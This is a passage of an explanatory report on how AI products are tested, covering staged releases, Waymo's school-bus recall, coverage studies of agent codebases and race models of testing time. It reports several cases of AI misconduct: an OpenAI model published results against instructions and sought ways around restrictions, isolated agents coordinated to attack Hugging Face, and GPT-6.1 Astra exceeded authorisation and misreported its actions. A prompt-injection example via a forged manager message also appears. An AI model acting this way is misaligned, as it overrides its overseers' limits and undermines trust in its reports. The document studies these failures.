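Developers can also release a model to a few users first and watch for problems. The refund shop might have its assistant draft replies for an employee to send, then let it answer 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. If the assistant gives one customer in 1,000 a false promise and the shop expects 100,000 conversations, a full release would mislead about 100 people, while a release to 1% would mislead about one. The smaller release is also less likely to expose the fault, since there is a 37% chance that it would not appear in any of the 1,000 conversations.

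The reason for this approach is that models can fail in ways nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such model, built to work unaided for very long periods. After the usual tests, a limited group of employees began to use it, and it behaved in ways the tests had not captured. In one case, it published results on a public website after being told to post them only inside the company. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it.

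OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also retrained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access. The new tests would have been hard to write beforehand because no earlier model had been persistent enough to fail them.

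The objection to a limited release is that it uses people as test subjects. Unlike OpenAI's employees, who knew they were trying an experimental model, ChatGPT's users in April 2025 had no warning, and some were asking for health advice. People who never use the product can also be hurt, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, and an apology or a better version cannot undo an injury.

Limited release also works only if somebody recognizes the failure. The A/B test of GPT-4o was a limited release, and its results favored the flattering model. Before widening access, a developer should decide what to measure, which result will stop the release and who will order the stop. Developers can get some of the same information without exposing customers to unchecked output by having employees review the model's drafts or by replaying past conversations.

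### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis test both arguments. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety agency, opened an investigation the next month and said the car had first stopped and then driven on. The car would have passed a test that required it only to stop, just as SMIRK's two collisions were recorded as passes.

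School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record drivers who pass them illegally. In November 2025, the school district told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed buses 19 times since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. In one case, a child was still in the road. None of these incidents injured anyone.

Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars in December 2025. The remedy was a software update, which the company said it had finished installing in November, so the cars stayed in service. The district later reported more violations. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which had investigated Elaine Herzberg's death, opened its own investigation.

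Supporters of learning from failures after release can point out that nobody was hurt, that cameras caught the failures, and that one update reaches every car, while no warning reaches every human driver. Waymo's overall safety record was also much better than human drivers'. But that record is an average over millions of miles, nearly all of them without a stopped school bus, so parents in Austin could learn little from it about the danger near school buses.

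Limited release is also harder to defend here than it was for OpenAI's long-running model. The traffic code already required cars to wait for school buses, so Waymo could have tested for this on a closed course with different buses, lights and crossing times. Real traffic might still have revealed combinations that those tests missed. But once the first update had failed, the cautious response was to narrow the conditions in which the cars could operate until a new fix had passed. The district asked Waymo to do this by keeping its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined, and the district had no authority to make it stop.

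## How far AI testing lags, and why

To find out how well AI developers test beyond single cases like Waymo's, researchers have counted the tests in open-source projects and interviewed people who build AI products. In 2026, popular AI agents were about as likely as other popular software to have tests. But the agents' tests skipped much of the code that handles a model's output and rarely checked how an agent responds to deliberate manipulation.

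### Projects with and without tests

*Beyond Accuracy: An Empirical Study on Unit Testing in Open-source Deep Learning Projects* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,129 projects that use neural networks. It counted a project as tested if any of its Python files had "test" in its name or path, and 68% of the projects had no such file. This method may overstate how many projects are tested, since a file called "test.py" in a machine-learning project may only run the model on its test set.

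The neural-network projects came from Papers With Code, a website that matched research papers with their code. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that some researchers care more about their results than about testing the code. Ordinary projects often lack tests too, though the share varies widely with which projects a study includes. *A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns* (2017) found test files in only 17% of open-source projects, with 8% of very small projects and 67% of large ones having them. An earlier study cited in *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (2024) left out trivial projects and found test cases in 62% of the more than 20,000 projects it examined. The neural-network projects, at 32%, fall between the 17% and 62% averages.

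*Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026), a newer study, compares 335 "vibe-coded" projects with other projects on GitHub, a website that hosts software. Makers of vibe-coded projects describe what they want and let AI write the code with little review. In a control group of similar age and popularity, 57.0% of projects had tests. In three groups of projects with the most stars, which users give to projects they like, the share was 88.4% to 94.6%.

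Of the vibe-coded projects, 52.8% had tests. The share rose from 18% of projects started in February and March 2025 to 72% of those started in October and November 2026. Hora and colleagues suggest that coding agents may increasingly write tests without being asked. If so, a test file is becoming weaker evidence that anyone has thought about what to test.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed the code, settings and documentation of 157 AI agent projects with at least 100 stars in May 2026. They found conventional tests in 137 (87.3%). The comparison with popular software isn't exact, because Hora and colleagues chose the most-starred projects on GitHub, which have far more than 100 stars, and some of those are probably AI agents too. But nothing in these figures suggests that agent projects are less likely to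 have tests than popular software projects.

The differences appear in what the tests are for:

| Kind of test | Example | Agent projects that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | The program saves a setting correctly | 137 of 157 |
| Security or safety | The agent can't open a blocked website | 95 of 157 |
| Evaluation, benchmark or simulated attack | The agent chooses suitable tools for a task | 78 of 157 |
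| Prompt injection or another adversarial test | The agent ignores instructions hidden in a file | 8 of 157 |

Prompt injection means putting instructions into text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. A customer of the refund shop could try it by pasting in a fake message from the manager approving a $500 payment. Dai and colleagues found no tests for this kind of problem in 97.8% of the projects they considered exposed to it. They counted only tests in the public code, so companies may have others. They also recorded whether a test existed but not whether it worked, so the higher counts in the table may be too favorable.

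### How much of an agent the tests check

Programmers commonly measure how thorough a set of tests is in two ways. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. The mutation score is the share of deliberately inserted faults that the tests catch. A single test of the refund function at $50 runs the whole function, so line coverage is 100%. But it catches only one of the five faulty conditions in the earlier table of boundary tests, a mutation score of 20%. The five boundary tests together catch all five.

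In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured both for ten large open-source agents, each with more than 10,000 stars. They paid particular attention to harness code that depends on the model's output. In the refund assistant, that code would include the line that reads the amount from the model's payment request and the line that compares it with the limit.

| Measure | Average | Lowest | Highest |
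|---|---|---|---|
| Model-dependent lines that the tests run | 44.3% | 5.4% | 92.8% |
| All lines that the tests run | 49.5% | 20.8% | 72.0% |
| Inserted faults caught in model-dependent code | 33.6% | 3.6% | 70.9% |

RD-Agent, which automates data research, had the lowest figure in every row, and the programming agent Kimi Code had the highest. On average, about 38% of the inserted faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting the fault, so running more lines would not be enough to catch them all.

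Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 places where the harness makes a decision that depends on the model's output. Existing tests covered every outcome at 26% of these, some outcomes at 25%, and none at 50%. Coverage was highest for rules that permit or forbid an action, where tests covered every outcome for half of them, compared with 18% for decisions about recovering from an error. A tester can easily make a policy check return "yes" and then "no", but simulating an error halfway through a task requires a realistic history of earlier steps.

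Tests of ordinary software appear to be more thorough. Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues found average line coverage of 63.8% per file in 45 popular Java projects, with half the files above 81% (*Mind the Gap: The Difference Between Coverage and Mutation Score Can Guide Testing Efforts*, 2023). *Characterizing High-Quality Test Methods* (2022) reports mutation scores of 73% to 86% for five popular Java projects. Error handling is hard to test in ordinary programs too, but *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) found that the libraries' tests caught 68% of 12,331 faults inserted into error-handling code.

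These comparisons probably exaggerate the gap. The agents are written in Python and TypeScript, and the studies used different tools to insert faults. The five Java projects with high scores were the ones left after the researchers discarded any whose tests failed. Averaging over files also gives short files the same weight as long ones. The Java figures therefore support the claim that tests of these agents are thinner than tests of well-kept ordinary software, but they can't establish how much thinner.

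A comparison within each agent avoids most of these problems, because the language, the team and the project's age are the same. Model-dependent lines had lower coverage than the project as a whole in eight of the ten agents, but on average the difference was only five percentage points. When Xiong and colleagues counted branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision, coverage was slightly higher in the model-dependent code (41.2% compared with 36.8%). Much of the shortfall therefore affects these agents' code in general, not just the parts that depend on the model.

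The missing tests matter because the untested code contains faults. Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write new tests and gives it information about the data and setup each part of the harness needs. The ten agents had 11 codebases because one agent had split into several parts, and the researchers tested 100 functions from each codebase. HarnessTester found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones by the time the paper appeared.

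One of the bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates websites. Before the program saves a record of the agent's actions, it replaces passwords and access keys with placeholders. But it missed any in a list inside another list and saved them in readable form. The correct behavior was clear, and an ordinary test could check for it.

Generating these tests cost $81.64, not counting the time people spent inspecting failures. The method still misses most faults. In a separate trial, it exposed 43 of 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, while the best general-purpose tools exposed two.

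### What product teams report

Public code shows little about how companies test products built on somebody else's model. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build such products, at organizations from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies, for *Results-Actionability Gap*. Twelve said they began with informal "vibe checks" like OpenAI's. Thirteen had tried automated tests, but only three used a model as a grader.

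The most common difficulty, which 17 of the 19 participants described, was turning a test result into an improvement. One team measured groundedness, meaning how far the supplied documents support the chatbot's answers. When a participant asked the developers what they would do if the score was 0.5, the best answer was that they would monitor trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another participant explained that a failure might come from the combination of six components, which the team would have to test separately to find the cause.

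In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) studied the same problems at Microsoft through 26 interviews and a survey. They emailed 12,878 people and received 332 responses, 182 of them about language models. The table shows how many respondents reported some of the main problems.

| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Testing takes manual effort | 76.6% |
| Evaluations that use language models give unreliable results | 65.6% |
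| There are too many variables to test with confidence | 52.0% |
| Teams choose what to measure case by case | 46.5% |
| Evaluation infrastructure is inflexible or hard to use | 43.1% |
| Moving to another model causes problems | 40.4% |
| Teams lack proper evaluation methods | 36.3% |
| The definition of a bug is unclear | 29.6% |

van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of these figures, writing that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation methods. The first figure is a share of respondents rather than of effort, and the second is the share who reported a lack of proper methods.

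All the interviewed teams released new features to a small group first, but only 29.6% of survey respondents had tried running automatic evaluations on a regular schedule, which is routine for tests of ordinary code. Both studies relied on volunteers, and the survey's response rate was below 3%, so it may overrepresent people with strong views about testing. The survey answers date from 2024, and the interviews with 19 practitioners took place in early 2025, when models were much weaker. Still, the two studies found similar problems in very different organizations.

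### Which explanations fit

Teams have trouble testing for a quality that nobody has defined. Thirteen of the 19 practitioners struggled to say what they should measure, and one did not know what good output looked like until the product was in use. One interviewee at Microsoft had been in many arguments over the question "What is a bug?" This lack of definitions helps explain weak tests of tone or usefulness. It can't explain why prompt-injection tests are so rare, since everybody agrees that the refund assistant must not pay $500 because of a forged message, and it can't explain the bug in Browser Use either.

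Varying outputs also make models hard to test. One practitioner's model worked "two times in five", so a single pass or failure meant little. Testers can handle this with repeated trials, which take longer and cost more. To test the harness, they can avoid the problem by replacing the model with a stand-in that always returns a prepared reply. All ten agents in the study by Xiong and colleagues had such tests.

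The difference was in how well developers had organized the stand-ins. Kimi Code has reusable functions that produce realistic model replies, simulate a sequence of tool calls and imitate the servers the agent connects to. Developers can easily combine these into a new test. OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, also has many stand-ins, but developers often have to assemble the right combination again for each test. OpenClaw's tests ran 57% of its model-dependent lines, compared with 93% for Kimi Code. Random outputs therefore don't justify leaving a harness untested, though building good stand-ins takes effort.

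Labels and human judgment are also hard to get. The 19 practitioners said that specialists were expensive and that colleagues found grading boring. At Microsoft, developers generally can't read customers' conversations, which protects customers' privacy but prevents the team from analyzing the failures that matter most. Many teams have a model generate test data instead, and 42.1% of survey respondents reported problems with relying on such data.

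The cost of model runs is usually a smaller obstacle, at least for one round of tests. HarnessTester's runs cost under $100, and the agent tests described earlier cost $225 for all 500 software tasks. But a team that ran those 500 tasks five times after every daily change would spend more than $1,100 a day, unless it ran only a sample on most days.

The difficulty that 17 of the 19 practitioners described comes from faults with no obvious line of code to fix. Suppose the refund assistant tells a customer that returns close after 14 days, when the policy allows 30. The failed test looks the same whether the software that looks up the policy found an old page, the prompt was ambiguous, or the model didn't use the right page.

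The shop can narrow this down by checking which page the model received. If it was the old one, the shop can supply the right page by hand and rerun the test. A correct answer would suggest that the fault is in the lookup software, which a programmer can repair. If the answer is still wrong, the shop can try rewording the prompt, but it can't edit the line of the model that produced "14", because no such line exists. A new prompt may also break a case that used to work.

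This is the best explanation for the weak testing of whole products, because a team that can't act on a bad score has little reason to test again. But the explanation doesn't apply to the harness, where developers had already fixed or proposed fixes for 64 of the 88 new bugs.

Responsibility is also often divided. When a Microsoft engineer's dashboard was missing two weeks of data, the engineer had to track down the other team that owned the system behind it. Another practitioner described an employer worried about invented answers, while the supplier, the users and the technical staff each cared about something else. One team chose to measure groundedness because the other groups objected to it least. A company also can't repair the model in its product if the model belongs to a supplier. Yet small startups described similar difficulties to those of large companies, and open-source developers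 who control both the harness and its tests also leave much of it untested. Divided responsibility therefore seems to add to the problem rather than be its main cause.

Research habits may explain the 2024 figure of 68%, since those projects came largely from published papers, but not the agent projects of 2026, most of which have conventional tests. Habits from ordinary programming can also hinder AI testing. A Microsoft data scientist said engineers expected every benchmark case to pass, as in a unit test. The data scientist had to explain that 63 failures could be acceptable because they showed the system's limits.

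Finally, suppliers keep replacing the models that products are built on. A Microsoft engineer said that every change of model meant repeating the offline evaluations, the simulated attacks and the safety board's review, followed by an A/B test. Teams that test by hand have to redo most of the work each time, though this also gives them a good reason to automate. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the others, because the survey doesn't show how often a supplier changed a model when the team hadn't chosen to switch.

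None of these explanations accounts for all the ordinary code that agent developers leave untested. Many of these agents are young, fast-growing projects, and a team rushing to release the next version may put off building the stand-ins that thorough tests require.

### Safe places to test agents

An agent that can run commands needs a test environment where its mistakes do no harm. For the refund assistant, the shop's test database is enough. An agent with access to files, websites and programs needs a sandbox, a restricted environment isolated from the rest of the computer and network. Dai and colleagues found 148 projects in which a model's decisions could lead to commands on the host computer, and 103 had some form of sandbox. In the other 45, a developer who wants to test dangerous commands may have to build one first.

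A sandbox must also withstand the agent being tested. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing highly capable agents now also requires developers to secure and monitor the test environment.

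### Informal checks as an adaptation

van der Maden and colleagues object to treating vibe checks as a sign of bad practice. They call them a necessary adaptation to language models and want researchers to help teams make them more systematic instead of replacing them. They argue that general benchmarks reveal little about a particular product, that users can reasonably disagree about what a good answer is, and that automatic scores often don't show what to change. New evaluation tools can also take longer to learn than they seem worth. One practitioner called informal checks "irreplaceable".

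OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o supports part of this view, since staff who talked with the model sensed a problem that the scores did not show. Watching users can be just as informative. One practitioner described sessions in which engineers saw a bug but the user was delighted with the result.

Practitioners may keep using informal checks because they lack time, tools or training, and not necessarily because the technology requires them. Several of the 19 practitioners were dissatisfied with their own methods, and one called them "not at all scientific". Another said that a team benefits most when its evaluation tools are ready before it starts building.

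Informal checks also depend on who does the checking. One team thought its chatbot's tone was fine until a young Black woman who tried it said it was patronizing. The team could not have discovered this from its own impressions, however carefully it recorded them. Testing with a wider range of people would help, and so would turning the conversations that drew complaints into test cases.

Two practitioners found ways to make judgment more systematic. One, who was building a writing assistant, ran the same prompt for different fictional characters and scored each reply in a spreadsheet based on how it would sound aloud. The scores were still subjective, but the practitioner could repeat the comparison on the next version. The other listed outcomes the product had to avoid, turned them into requirements, and linked every test to a requirement. A failed test then showed which requirement the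 product had broken, although the team might still have to search for the cause.

Informal checks are easiest to justify early on, when a team is still finding out what can go wrong. They are much harder to justify as a way to catch regressions and rare failures. An employee who chats with the refund assistant for an afternoon may notice a cold or patronizing reply, but will probably miss a payment error that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, and cannot see an unmasked password in a file that the conversation never shows.

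## Market pressure and testing time

Each day a company spends testing a finished product delays income and may let a competitor release first, but it also gives testers another chance to find a serious fault before customers do. How long to test depends on how the losses from delay compare with the harm from faults that more testing would catch. A company that bears only part of that harm has a reason to stop early.

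### A simple model of testing time

The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers. A company has finished a product and is deciding how many more days, *t*, to test it. Each day of delay costs the company *c*. At the start, the product has a chance *p* of containing a serious fault, and the company will lose *D* if it releases the product with that fault. Testers find the fault at a steady rate *k*, so the chance that the product still has it after *t* days is p · e^(−kt). The company wants to minimize its total expected cost:

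ct + Dp · e^(−kt)

One more day of testing costs *c* and reduces the expected loss by about kDp · e^(−kt). That saving shrinks as testing continues, and the company should stop when it has fallen to *c*, which happens at

t = ln(kDp/c) / k

Suppose delay costs $2 million a day, the fault would cost $500 million, and the product has a 40% chance of containing it. If the fault is there, testers have about a 5% chance of finding it each day (k = 0.05). The first day of testing then saves about $10 million on average and costs $2 million. The best time to stop is after ln(5)/0.05, or about 32 days.

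| Situation | Best testing time | Chance that the fault remains |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 32 days | 8% |
| Delay costs twice as much | 18 days | 16% |
| The company bears only half of the loss | 18 days | 16% |
| Delay costs five times as much | 0 days | 40% |
| Testers find faults twice as fast | 23 days | 4% |

The best testing time depends only on the ratio between the cost of delay and the company's share of the loss, so either doubling the cost of delay or halving the company's share shortens it by about 14 days.

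In the third row, customers or strangers bear the other $250 million. Testing for the missing 14 days would cost the company about $28 million and reduce the total expected loss by $40 million, so it would be worth doing overall. But the company would save only $20 million of that, so it releases the product without the extra testing.

Better tools also shorten testing, as the last row shows, but they halve the remaining risk. A shorter testing period therefore does not by itself show that a company has become less careful.

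### Release dates for ordinary software

Software engineers have used almost the same formula since about 1980. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, restate a model by Goel and Okumoto in which testing a program for long enough would reveal *a* faults on average. Testers find each fault at rate *b*. Fixing a fault costs c₁ during testing and c₂ after release, and testing costs c₃ per day, which can include the cost of a late delivery. The best release date is then

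T = ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃) / b

This is the illustration's formula written with different letters. If testing or delay is expensive enough, the best choice is not to test at all. If repairs after release are expensive enough, the best testing time is as long as the product's useful life, so the company should never release it.

The model assumes that testers find faults at a constant rate. Awasthi and Chaudhary cite work by Ohba, who argued that some faults depend on others and observed that discoveries start slowly and then speed up. If a fault takes 20 days to find on average, testers find 22% of faults in the first five days at a constant rate, but only 9% on Ohba's curve. If testing a language model follows Ohba's curve, testers will find far fewer faults in the first few days than the constant-rate model predicts.

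The model also includes only costs that the company pays. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) counts repair costs only until the warranty ends, so any faults customers find later do not affect the calculation. The method partly corrects for this by requiring a minimum level of reliability at release, though it lets managers accept slightly less.

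### Races between developers

These formulas use a fixed number for the cost of delay, but in practice the cost depends on what competitors do. Several economists and philosophers have modeled this dependence.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

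If nobody knows anybody's capability, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *es* more than losing to a rival, so the gain is εes/μ. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if this figure is above 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%.

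*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each spends a larger share on speed when it has more rivals. Once the number of companies passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though each expects that reaching the goal would do it more harm than good. Dropping out would not protect a company from a disaster caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

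Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons laboratories rush: finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, and each laboratory considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates. Gan applies this to three laboratories during the period when AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. When they race, they put half of their computing power into making models more capable and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common limit that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

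Much of this result comes from the inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of the contest until racing laboratories spent half their computing power on research. The calculation therefore does not show that competition drives real companies. How much each of the two reasons matters also depends on the assumed danger. Removing the contest closes 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit, averaged over the two orders in which the reasons can be removed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, that share falls to 44%, and the shared danger becomes the larger reason.

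Race models differ on whether one company's caution makes its rivals more cautious. In Gan's main case, when one laboratory slows down to the common limit by itself, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common limit achieves. More generally, Gan's rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is large compared with what every surviving company keeps, and by speeding up if it is small. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that rivals in their model should slow down if a company can convincingly commit to doing so.

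The models also differ on whether companies should know more about each other. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 face a 50% chance of disaster if they know nothing about anyone's capability and 67% if they know everyone's. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It models two companies that can change speed at any time and share a risk whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk is high enough, constant racing stops being stable and both companies can hold back out of self-interest, but this restraint is harder to sustain if each can hide new abilities for a while.

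The difference arises because the teams in the older model choose only once and can use what they know only to judge how close the race is, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond when they see a rival speed up. Their result is awkward for testing, because a company that tests a model privately for months also hides it during that time. Outside testers with early access could reduce this problem if they could tell others what they found.

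All these models simplify how safety improves. In Fudenberg and Koh's, safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the companies do. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two identical players learn about safety at a rate neither can change, along the same kind of curve as the testers in the illustration. A real company can hire more testers or buy better tools to learn faster.

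### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simple race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback at the end, and each of their own unsafe choices made this more likely. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

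Both predictions that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players made unsafe choices about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and people who generally liked taking risks were not noticeably more likely to make them.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had made one in the previous round. Players who were ahead chose safety more often, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

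Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment does not show how people would have behaved without a race. The players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI company can put other people at risk. The experiment does suggest that people respond to a competitor's visible risk-taking, which is how companies are assumed to behave in the race models.

### The reports of April 2025

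On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time for testing its models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough work. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought that OpenAI should be more cautious now. Under the formula, a larger possible loss justifies longer testing, which supports the tester's view if newer models can do more damage.

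OpenAI had promised to test whether someone could misuse a model after fine-tuning it (training it further on specialized material such as biology), but the Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, weaker models. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints (versions saved before training is complete) rather than the model it released.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

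Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites unnamed people as saying that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into testing, too late for a few days of testing to catch them. It also cites unnamed people as saying that in 2024 OpenAI sent invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team had run the tests.

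These claims do not all rest on the same kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Testers had days for o3 and six months for GPT-4 | Eight unnamed people |
| OpenAI planned the GPT-4o party before the safety tests | An unnamed person |
| The safety report for o3-mini gives a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models | The published report |
| Automated tests made the work faster without making it too thin | A named manager at OpenAI |
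| The companies are "all in a rush" | Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher |

The unnamed sources took part in the work or knew about it, but readers cannot check what they said or ask which tests they meant. Kokotajlo criticized OpenAI on the record but left the company in 2024, before it tested o3. Heidecke was in a position to know but had an interest in defending the company. Anyone can check the o3-mini report, but it shows only that OpenAI did not publish a result.

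The comparison between six months and a few days may also be uneven. GPT-4's testers had at most six months, and none of these accounts includes the hours that people and automated tests spent on either model. The accounts also cover only OpenAI, so they cannot show whether its competitors made similar cuts.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, followed it with two more models within weeks, and planned another for October. At that pace, OpenAI could give each model six months of testing only if it tested several at once.

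### Releases that companies held back in 2026

OpenAI never released that October model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorized, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Gangwar writes that OpenAI had expected a major improvement in the model's ability to work without help, which makes both faults more serious.

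This is good evidence against the view that OpenAI will release anything to stay ahead. A named manager gave specific reasons, and the company gave up a planned product in a month when it was competing hard. The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI tests for long enough, because even a company that had tested for only a few days would hold back a product that failed. Once testers have found a fault, the company no longer has to weigh the cost of delay against a fault that is only possible. In the illustration, releasing a product with a known fault would cost $500 million, as much as 250 days of delay.

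Holding back this model probably also cost OpenAI less than holding back a first product would have, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the halt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of how companies make such decisions. Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

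On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its filters against misuse improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim was for safety and security measures to keep up with development. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that he may extend the training delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

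The release pause resembles a release threshold because it lasts until the filters are good enough rather than until a fixed date. But Anthropic decides when they are good enough, and customers can keep paying for its existing models in the meantime.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. A delay may cost less than managers fear if investors expect caution to prevent an expensive failure or attract customers. One day's share price is weak evidence for this, since investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement. Nolan also reports growing criticism of Anthropic from people who work on AI safety and were once its closest allies.

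### Requests for common rules

Several company leaders want rules that would slow everyone down. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

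The November essay, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes as a sequel, proposes legislation with five parts:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- control over the pace of the most advanced development

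Amodei still opposes stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The race models explain why a company might want such rules even if it isn't especially public-spirited. A company that would prefer to test for longer may fall behind rivals that don't, and a common rule removes that disadvantage. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about public calls for regulation. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of companies already in the lead. Both could be true of the same rule, since a requirement for long and expensive testing would reduce the pressure to hurry but would also be easier for a large company to meet than for a small one.

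Amodei argues that competition can raise standards as well as lower them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but it is Amodei's own impression, and he has a stake in the strategy.

So far, the companies have agreed on safety checks but not on limits to how fast they develop AI. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

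Gan's model suggests why this may not be enough. If every laboratory raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe during a race falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further, but the laboratories respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. If there is also a common limit on capability research, the chance falls to 4%. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but people often do go faster when they feel safer.

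Political support for a limit is also uncertain. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes President Trump's post that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that companies' talk of slowing down had brought little change and that governments should write the rules.

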